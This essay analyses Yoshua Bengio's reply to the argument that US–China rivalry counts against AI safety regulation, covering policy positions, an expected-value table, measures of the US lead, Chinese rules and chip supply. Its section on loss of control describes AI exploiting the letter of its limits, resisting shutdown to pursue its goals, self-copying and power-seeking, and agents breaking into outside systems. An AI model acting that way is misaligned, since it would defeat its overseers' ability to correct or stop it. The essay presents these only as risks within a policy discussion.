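# Bengio on whether US–China rivalry argues against AI safety regulation

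## The essay and the race argument it answers

In July 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which answers thirteen objections to the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous. One objection is that China will overtake the United States and its allies if they slow down for the sake of safety. American officials now regularly use this objection to argue against regulating AI.

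Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2023 he began warning in public about where those systems might lead. When he wrote the essay, he was chairing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence involving more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The essay collects replies he had worked out over a year of debates, many of them with his friend Yann LeCun, who shared the prize and thinks very differently about the risks. Each objection has a heading addressed to the people who hold it, and the eighth is for those concerned with "the US-China cold war".

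Two laws were in dispute that summer. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic harms, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut them down. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. Bengio argues for regulation in general and names neither law in the essay. He prefers laws that set out principles and leave the regulator room to adapt, and cites the US aviation regulator as an example. In this debate, "safety rules" are binding duties on the developers of the most advanced AI, such as testing, incident reporting, licensing and protecting models from theft.

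Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. Bengio leaves physical work out of the definition, and he sets aside whether such a system would be conscious or "truly" intelligent, because the danger depends on what it can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) clearly surpasses human experts across cognitive tasks. He thinks getting from AGI to ASI could take only months. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, without rest. The copies would build better AI, which would speed up the work again.

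Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and humans can no longer stop or correct it. Bengio traces the problem to how these systems are made. Developers design how an AI learns, but what it learns is complex and opaque. Suppose they give it a goal and a written description of what it must not do. This works if the goal is easy to reach within those limits, but if it is hard, optimisation tends to find readings that satisfy the wording of the limits and defeat their purpose, much as a good legal team does with a statute. Staying switched on is also useful for almost any goal, so an AI could come to resist shutdown without anyone having asked for it. Someone could also build in that resistance deliberately. Bengio doesn't present any of this as certain, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about it.

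### The argument in four premises

Bengio states the objection in a few sentences. Its holders have a fuller case:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive military and economic power.
2. China would use that power against democracies.
3. Safety rules slow the United States and do not slow China.
4. The harm of Chinese supremacy outweighs the added risk of an AI accident.

Therefore the United States should not accept safety rules that slow its AI development. Bengio accepts some of these premises and disputes others.

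Leopold Aschenbrenner published a detailed defence of the first premise a month before Bengio's essay. He had worked at OpenAI on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he had raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University, and he later founded an AI investment fund. On 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness* (Kannegieter 2024). Its chapter on China, "The free world must prevail", uses the 1991 Gulf War as its model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

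Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, so nuclear deterrence would no longer work. If AI improves itself fast enough, he adds, a lead of only months could be decisive.

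The argument depends on AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. The Gulf War is good evidence about the effect of a gap of decades in weapons already built and deployed, but it is no evidence that a two-year gap in AI would turn into one. Building factories and testing weapons takes time, which greater intelligence may not shorten much. Aschenbrenner grants that there could be many such frictions. He answers that an advantage can be decisive well short of godlike power, which is fair, but it leaves open how much of the century's progress would arrive within the decade.

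Bengio is careful about the second premise. He says he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, but he worries about what any dictator could do with ASI. A police force and an army of machines, perfectly obedient to one person, would prevent the coups and uprisings that have ended past dictatorships. He cites the internment of Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan as reasons not to count on restraint. He also does not assume that Western values are correct. He writes that he doesn't know which values are, and so wants to preserve societies that can discover and fix their mistakes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the case without these qualifications. In remarks at two AI summits, which the committee published as *We Must Do Both*, he warned that if China wins, AI "will be a tool for global surveillance and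 control".

Cruz has also stated the third premise plainly. Opening the hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he told colleagues that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that the country could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation or adoption. As evidence, he cited the internet, which the United States regulated lightly in the 1990s while Europe regulated it heavily. He said the two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He added that companies in the European Union attract 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups. He saw President Biden's executive order on AI, which laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, as a move toward the European approach.

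This is weak support for the premise. Cruz attributes the gap between America and Europe to shale oil and gas as well as to technology. More importantly, the premise is about America and China, and in his opening statement he doesn't discuss whether Beijing's own rules slow Chinese developers. Aschenbrenner at least considers that the Chinese Communist Party may come to see AI as a threat to itself and "impose stifling regulation", though he wouldn't count on it.

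The fourth premise has to be judged for each rule separately, rather than by asking only which disaster would be worse. A rule raises the chance of Chinese supremacy by some amount and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by some amount, and each change has to be multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. Even someone who fears Chinese supremacy more than anything else could accept a rule that causes a week's delay and reject one that causes a two-year delay.

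Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's language leaves little room for that sort of weighing. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as reported by Seth (2026) in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He went further in September, according to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*, a Spanish-language wire report. He told an audience in Washington that if China won the race, there would be no day after tomorrow, nothing else would matter, and even America's enormous defence budget would no longer be enough to protect it. If losing the race means losing everything, then almost no delay is acceptable, unless an accident could also mean losing everything.

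Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies a further assumption in the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and points out that it makes strategic sense only if the advantage lasts. If a rival can match a new capability within months, dropping a safety rule gives a lead of only months.

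### Two versions of the argument

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the argument changes a good deal depending on their view.

Some discount the risk of losing control of AI. President Trump did so in Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Cruz's emphasis is similar. When the Senate Commerce Committee quotes him on mitigating AI's dangers, he talks about a law against fake sexual images and does not mention systems escaping human control.

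People who take this view can easily accept the fourth premise, because they see little to weigh against it. The first premise is harder for them to defend. The main reason to think a short lead could be decisive is that AI will accelerate AI research until machines far outstrip people. It is hard to believe this about the race with China and still dismiss ASI as science fiction when discussing accidents.

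A defender of the argument could rest the first premise on more ordinary advantages. The Republican congressman Brian Mast has argued that even a six-day lead matters, because the country ahead has six days to find and fix the holes in its software, while a country six days behind gives its rival that time to exploit them. (The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted the news article containing his remarks.) This is a sensible worry about cyberattacks, but they are a much smaller harm than the end of democracy, so the fourth premise becomes weaker too.

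Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during what he calls the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly improves AI. He thinks the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computing power from making systems more capable to alignment research, the work of making them do what their developers intend. Only a country well ahead could do this. If the lead were two months, he argues in Situational Awareness, fear of China would drive the United States through the explosion at full speed with no margin for safety. If it were two years, the country could "cash in" part of the lead and get the hard decisions right.

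He regards an early treaty as "fanciful" because any government that takes ASI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up, and each side would be tempted to break the agreement in secret before the other did. He proposes a deal later, once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

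This version is more serious because pointing out that AI is dangerous isn't enough to answer it. But it supports the case against regulation less than opponents may want. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is that the country "radically lock down the AI labs", since he thinks China could easily steal their algorithms or their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A legal duty to guard them would itself be a safety rule, and an expensive one. On Aschenbrenner's account, a lead also helps safety only because it gives the leading country time to slow down, so a government that rejects every delay to protect its lead gives up that benefit.

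Amodei holds a similar view. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But he would limit any slowdown by democracies so that American companies keep their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. In an earlier essay quoted by Futurism, Amodei wrote that careful development and staying ahead of autocracies were in "genuine tension".

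### The argument in policy

Officials have used the argument to block rules and to soften them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Abiri recounts that its supporters warned America would otherwise lose the race to China. About a year later Trump put off signing an executive order on AI because, he told reporters, he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, according to the article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. It asks companies to share advanced models before release but lets them refuse.

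The official position has never quite been that there should be no oversight. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", provided the United States did not lose its edge over China. ABC News reports that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without saying what it might be, and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Bessent had been more specific in May, during a summit in Beijing. He said in an interview that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

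## Bengio's reply, step by step

Bengio answers the race argument in one long paragraph, and he spends more than half of it agreeing with the people he is answering.

### What Bengio grants

Bengio starts with military and economic power. He writes that China is the second AI superpower, and that some people believe it could turn AGI or ASI into weapons and get the upper hand, especially if the West slows down for safety. He calls this concern genuine and doesn't dispute it. He therefore leaves two premises of the race argument unchallenged, that leading in AI brings decisive power and that safety could weaken the United States' position in the race, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

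He then adds, "to be fair", that China fears the United States in the same way, and that this fear pushes the Chinese government to go faster. He doesn't develop the point, but it matters because people who make the race argument usually take China's speed as given. If China is partly reacting to the United States, an American push to go faster speeds up both countries and gains less of a lead than it seems to. American restraint wouldn't necessarily slow China down, though, because a government that fears falling behind might treat its rival's pause as a chance to catch up.

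Bengio believes democracies are much better than autocracies at protecting human rights. Autocratic governments already use face recognition and online surveillance to control dissent, and he thinks AGI could keep them in power and even lead to an autocratic world government. He therefore accepts that there is at least a serious risk that China would use its power against democracies. He understands why the prospect of first-strike weapons, including cyberweapons, makes many in the West unwilling to slow down. He calls the situation a "tragic dilemma", which suggests he doesn't regard the Chinese threat as hype.

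### "We all lose"

Bengio first asks how the West would avoid losing control of an ASI if it ignored safety and worked only on capabilities. If it does lose control, he writes, everyone loses, and "it won't matter what kind of political system one prefers."

Here Bengio answers the fourth premise, that Chinese supremacy would be worse than the added risk of an accident. Someone who thinks only about the race compares a world led by the United States with one led by China. Bengio adds a third outcome, in which neither country leads. A person who wants to win for the sake of democracy has good reason to avoid that outcome too.

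This is right, and it refutes anyone who treats winning as the only thing at stake. But it shows only how bad loss of control would be, not how likely it is or how much a particular safety rule would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks Chinese supremacy is likely and loss of control is remote can accept all of this and still want to race. Bengio's question is also about *ignoring* safety, which the more careful defenders of the race argument don't propose. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants a lead partly so that the United States has time to be cautious.

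Bengio next argues that each country has an interest in the other being careful. Neither wants its rival to make a catastrophic mistake, because a rogue ASI, one that has escaped human control, would not stop at a border. He suggests that the two could even collaborate on safety research, especially research that doesn't make AI more capable. That qualification matters because some safety research does make AI more capable, as Bengio concedes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper he wrote for the Aspen Strategy Group in October 2024. Technical guardrails, for example, depend on predicting harm, and better prediction is itself a capability. Sharing that work with a rival would increase the dangers as well as reduce them.

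Wanting a rival to be careful is also different from being careful yourself. An American official could hope for strict rules in Beijing and none in Washington. Bengio's later wording addresses this better. "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?" he said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), comparing AI to the management of nuclear risks. Each side has to accept rules to get the other to accept them. That gives the United States a reason to bargain, but not yet a reason to accept rules first.

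Bengio then disputes the idea that safety must come at the expense of progress. He argues that "we collectively have enough resources to do both" if the work starts now. He is probably right about money. In September 2026 Canada and Germany together gave LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Building a full-scale model his way would still take billions, but AI companies and large governments could afford that.

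Safety work also takes attention, chips and time, which are harder to buy. In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that competition leaves the companies little room to consider a different way of building AI: "It's not even money; it's attention." Chips running safety experiments are unavailable for training the next model. If safety testing finds a serious problem, the developer may have to hold the model back until someone fixes it. More money may shorten that delay without removing it. People who worry about the race are mostly worried about delay, so Bengio's point about investment doesn't fully answer them.

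Bengio recognises that time is short. The answers are needed before AGI arrives, and in 2024 he didn't think the world was investing enough to get them in time. If they come too late, he fears that leaders will give more weight to the threat of an adversary's supremacy than to the threat of losing control of AI, because centuries of war have made the first familiar and people will dismiss the second as speculation. So far his prediction looks accurate. In September 2026, The Korea Times reported that President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

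### The missing case for regulation

In this passage, Bengio asks for safety research, better incentives and cooperation with China. He never mentions regulation, so a senator could support all three requests and still vote against regulating AI.

Bengio makes his case for regulation in other parts of the essay. He tells those who trust companies to build safe AI that profit and safety can conflict, as they did with fossil fuels and with thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. A company gains from moving quickly but would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing one. He tells those who expect AGI only in many decades that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up and nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive. To those who think it is already too late to contain AI, he says that "even just reducing the probability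 of catastrophes would be a win". He suggests that non-profits could compete to design better tests for regulators, and that governments could make AI companies put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards.

These arguments don't address China, so a defender of the race argument could accept that American companies spend too little on safety and still object that an American law would bind only American companies. The passage on China also needs the other arguments, because a shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't show that legislation is the way to avoid it. Together they make a stronger case. Americans would suffer from a loss of control wherever it began, and American companies build the most advanced systems and have poor incentives to be careful. Regulating those companies would therefore reduce a danger to Americans even if China did nothing. This still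 leaves the objection that regulation would shrink the American lead.

One kind of rule might even help the United States keep its lead. In his section on treaties, Bengio argues that controlling the supply of advanced chips won't be sufficient if someone can steal the model weights, because running or adapting a finished model is cheap and doesn't need the best chips. He says the leading labs don't have a strong security culture, and he wants a rapid move to very strong cyber and physical security as AGI approaches. A duty to protect American models from theft also protects the American lead, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the labs locked down. This would have been Bengio's best argument for readers worried about China, but he doesn't make it in the passage addressed to them.

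### What he argued before and after

Bengio's earlier proposals covered China in more detail. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, told a working group of a US government advisory committee that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China. He wanted the two countries to agree on standards for managing and monitoring AI risks, and to promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's government and economy. Other countries could join once the two had agreed. Meanwhile, a coalition of democracies would do classified research on defences against rogue AIs.

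He described that coalition more fully in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023). Several democracies would fund independent, non-profit labs to build safe AIs that could fight rogue ones. The labs would share their advances with each other and keep the sensitive parts secret from everyone else. If one lab lost control of a system, that system would face several others at least as capable. The labs' rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance, and some of the safety methods would go to every country, including autocracies.

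In the same article, Bengio argues that authoritarian regimes are more likely to make unsafe decisions about AI because dictators face few checks, tend to be too sure of their own reading of events, and care most about staying in power. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he gives the example of a ruling clique that might convince itself an AI accident would spare its own members.

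This argument doesn't appear in the 2024 passage, and it poses a problem for Bengio's reply. If China would be the more careless developer, a Chinese lead would make loss of control more likely, and the United States could claim to be racing for the sake of safety. Bengio's best response is that democracies are safer because of their checks and balances, and a government in a hurry is tempted to skip them. He warns in the *Journal of Democracy* article that commercial or national pressure could start an arms race in which safety becomes a lower priority. It is hard to say how much of the democratic advantage would survive such a race.

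Bengio's Aspen paper of October 2024 adds to the reply by listing four threats: adversaries using AI to attack, AI undermining democratic debate through persuasion, the owner of the first ASI putting itself beyond the law, and loss of control. He says governments must reduce them together, and that racing to beat an adversary could greatly increase the last three. The person who gains unchecked power might be American. Bengio raises the possibility of a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office seizes total power, and notes that people may excuse a power grab by saying their enemies would otherwise do it first. So racing could damage the democracy it is supposed to protect, even if the ASI stays under control.

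Bengio also writes that regulation may not be enough. He suggests that companies could do their most advanced work in partnership with the state, under "a secured governmental umbrella", and sell safe products that come out of it. Many China hawks would find this easier to accept than a regulator. In the version on his own website, he adds that treaties could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian regimes that fear losing the race to ASI. That fear is a serious problem for the race argument, because the more decisive people expect ASI to be, the more reason a losing nuclear power has to do something desperate before its rival builds it.

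By April 2026, Bengio had come to think that an AI-powered dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control, as he told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had become more hopeful about the technical problem because of his own work on "Scientist AI", a system trained to estimate what is true rather than to please people. "We all lose" is a weaker reply to the threat of dictatorship, since the dictator wins. But Bengio thinks power could corrupt any single government, so he wants a coalition, starting with democracies, to control the most advanced AI together, rather than the United States alone.

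Bengio finally addressed regulation and the race in one argument in September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he urged governments to reject the companies' excuse that competition leaves them no choice. He answered "They can" to the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could, and said the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of decisions the companies make.

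Five months earlier he had told 80,000 Hours that companies and countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off. The two statements are compatible only if "they" means all the companies together. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. That risk is a good reason for a rule that binds everyone, and Bengio then said that the world shouldn't count on the companies to slow down. He called for licences for frontier AI, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to report all security incidents and show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

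In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio included licensing among the sensible ways to control a dangerous technology, but in the *Journal of Democracy* he warned that it could leave dangerous power in the hands of a few labs. At the Security Council he named the concentration of power as a global threat but did not explain how licensing would avoid adding to it. He also did not say what a country should do if its rival refuses to license its own developers, which is the first question a defender of the race argument would ask.

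### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the claim that "we all lose" can prove. Suppose an American official values US leadership at 100, Chinese supremacy at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. To compare policies, the official estimates the risk of catastrophe under each one and the chance that the United States leads if there is no catastrophe. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and an 80% chance of US leadership when catastrophe is avoided, its expected value is 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 70.4.

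| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance the US leads if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 80% | 70.4 |
| US caution alone, at a high cost to the lead | 10% | 60% | 68.4 |
| US caution alone, at a low cost to the lead | 10% | 75% | 76.5 |
| Caution by both countries | 5% | 80% | 83.6 |

The official already agrees with Bengio that a catastrophe is worse than Chinese supremacy. Racing is still the better choice if caution greatly lowers the US chance of leading, even though caution halves the risk of catastrophe. If caution lowers that chance by only five percentage points, it is clearly better than racing. It would be best for both countries to be cautious, but the United States can't choose that alone.

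Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which disagreements matter:

| Changed assumption | Racing | Costly caution alone | Cheap caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| Chinese supremacy is as bad as catastrophe (0) | 64.0 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| Racing harms American democracy, so leading is worth only 90 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| If China gets ahead, the risk is 20% whatever the US does | 70.4 | 66.8 | 75.5 |
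| The risk is 5% with racing and 2.5% with caution | 83.6 | 74.1 | 82.9 |

Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China won. Even an official who takes that literally, and gives Chinese supremacy a value of 0, should prefer caution that sacrifices little to racing. Bengio's Aspen argument about democracy at home greatly strengthens the case for caution. If racing lowers the value of American leadership by just ten points, even caution that sacrifices a lot is better than racing. His 2023 claim that autocracies are careless weakens the case for caution, but only slightly.

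The comparison between racing and caution depends heavily on the size of the risk. In his 2024 essay, Bengio cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He uses the figure to show, correctly, that the danger isn't far-fetched. But if racing carries a 5% risk and caution halves it, racing narrowly beats even caution that gives up little. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than Chinese supremacy, because it would also prevent all future generations, should object to the scale and put Chinese supremacy much closer to 100. At 90, both kinds of caution beat racing again, even with a 5% risk.

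Whether the United States should accept a safety rule depends on how much the rule lowers its chance of leading and how much it reduces the risk, so "we all lose" isn't enough to decide the question. With the original numbers, a rule that halves the risk is worth accepting as long as the United States keeps at least a 64% chance of leading.

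## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

How much a safety rule would hurt America's chance of leading depends on how long the lead is, how much the rule delays American developers, and whether Chinese developers face delays too.

### The length of the lead

The companies' newest models are private, so outside researchers can only estimate the lead by comparing published models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

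That number depends a good deal on the dates chosen. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. The gap was only about 52 days on that date, which is the better one for judging what China has. But Raschka points out that American labs may have reached the same score earlier with private models.

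Most other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap is longer for cybersecurity. Barry tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October 2026 for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These tests may slightly overstate the American lead, because a released Chinese model can be worse at hacking than its maker could have made it. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing it.

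The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models eight to ten months behind where the test data were private, but only four to six months behind where they were public. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the US lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that staying ahead shouldn't come at the expense of safety. A month later, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months.

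A lead of three to nine months supports arguments on both sides of the dispute. Opponents of regulation can say that the United States has very little time to spare. Supporters can say that winning gives very little time for safety, and they can cite Aschenbrenner, who thought a two-month lead would leave no margin at all. Both are right, because a long delay that binds only the United States could make it lose the lead, but keeping the lead won't give anyone long to work out how to control ASI.

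### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers have worked under binding rules since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. This weakens the race argument, which assumes that rules slow the United States and not China. In China, a company must file its algorithms with the authorities, pass a security assessment and keep its system's output in line with "core socialist values". The search company Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, according to Abiri, who calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth.

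The waits soon became shorter. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Before issuing the rules, Beijing had also dropped a draft requirement that every service have a licence, apparently to avoid holding back the industry.

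The Measures apply only to products offered to the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without registering it. They also deal mostly with content, and don't require a developer to show that people could stop a system that resisted shutdown. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, does cover loss of control, including the possibility of AI copying itself and trying to seize power from humans. But the Framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore.

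Chinese developers do face a regulatory burden, and Cruz was wrong to leave it out of his comparison. A defender of the race argument can still claim, more narrowly, that China's binding rules barely apply to the research that matters most for ASI, that the Chinese government can relax them whenever it likes, and that American rules on loss of control would impose duties that Chinese companies don't have.

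### What American rules would cost

A safety rule can reduce the lead once or keep reducing it. If a law requires two weeks of testing before each release, every release comes two weeks later than it would have, but the lead shrinks by two weeks only once, because work on the next model continues during the tests. A rule that makes research 10% slower reduces the lead by more than a month every year if China keeps its pace, which would eliminate a three-month lead in two and a half years. A six-month pause would turn the same lead into a three-month deficit.

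The effect on the US lead also depends on which activity a rule delays. Tests before public release needn't stop a company from using the model in its own laboratory. If the decisive advantage comes from AI that speeds up AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, delaying public release would do little to reduce it. The licences that Bengio proposed at the Security Council would cover training as well as release, so they could delay development too.

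Abiri argues that good regulation needn't slow an industry down, but takes most of his evidence from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try new products under supervision, and this cut the time to authorisation by 40% compared with its ordinary procedure. That doesn't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. He also cites a survey about digital assets in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth.

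His example from medicine is more useful, but it supports the other side at least as well. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is a great improvement, but the shorter review still takes more than three times as long as the US lead that Raschka measures. On financial costs, Abiri cites as a warning the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The leading AI companies could bear a large bill more easily than a small bank could. They are shorter of chips, expert staff and time than of money.

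AI companies also lose time when they are careless. Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that slowing frontier research somewhat might not slow the United States overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the time saved would offset some or all of the delay. This is plausible, but OpenAI already had every reason to avoid these setbacks and didn't, so it isn't obvious that a law would have prevented them. OpenAI also cancelled the release over safety concerns. A strict safety rule would cause the same sort of delay, so the cancellation can't simply be counted as time lost by going too fast.

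These delays, from Abiri and Parrack, are very different in size:

| Delay | Length | Compared with a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of most leading Chinese models, once paperwork was standard | Weeks | A fraction |
| OpenAI's failed runs, pauses and cancelled release | Weeks to months | A fraction, or possibly all of it |
| The first assessment of ERNIE Bot | About six months | About twice as long |
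| Median US review of a new drug | 9.9 months | More than three times as long |

Light duties, such as a written safety plan, incident reports and tests before release, probably belong in the first row. The leading companies already do much of this work, so a law would add only the required work they don't yet do. Moonshot, for example, measured its model's hacking ability without any American law requiring it. Licensing could belong in any row, because a well-staffed regulator with fixed deadlines might take weeks, while a new agency short of experts could easily take as long over its first case as China's regulator did over ERNIE Bot.

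### Chips and export controls

The US government already accepts expensive rules when it thinks they protect the country's lead. It restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, expected new restrictions to reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter (cited in Abiri).

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7% of the computing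 power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help narrow the gap.

Parrack concludes that the American advantage of about nine to one in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. If the United States had nine units of computing power and China had one, and each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5. He also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then use part of its advantage for safety and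 still keep up. He considers ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or the export controls failing.

With nine times the computing power, the United States ought to be further ahead than it is. The most likely explanation is that following is much cheaper than leading. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, when GPT-3 was released, and $450,000 two years later, according to figures in Abiri. A follower also knows that a result is possible and often roughly how to achieve it.

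If Chinese companies partly depend on American progress, a rule that slows that progress will slow them too. The American lead would still shrink, because Chinese companies also make discoveries of their own, but it would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

### Copied outputs and stolen weights

One cheap way to keep up with a leading AI developer is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

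People disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained by using American models to train their own. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees the practice as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot attributes the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) discusses whether the new Kimi rescued the reputation of Chinese AI in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 acknowledges that Chinese companies went quiet for two months after American labs strengthened their defences, which looked to many people like a confession, but offers K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model anyway.

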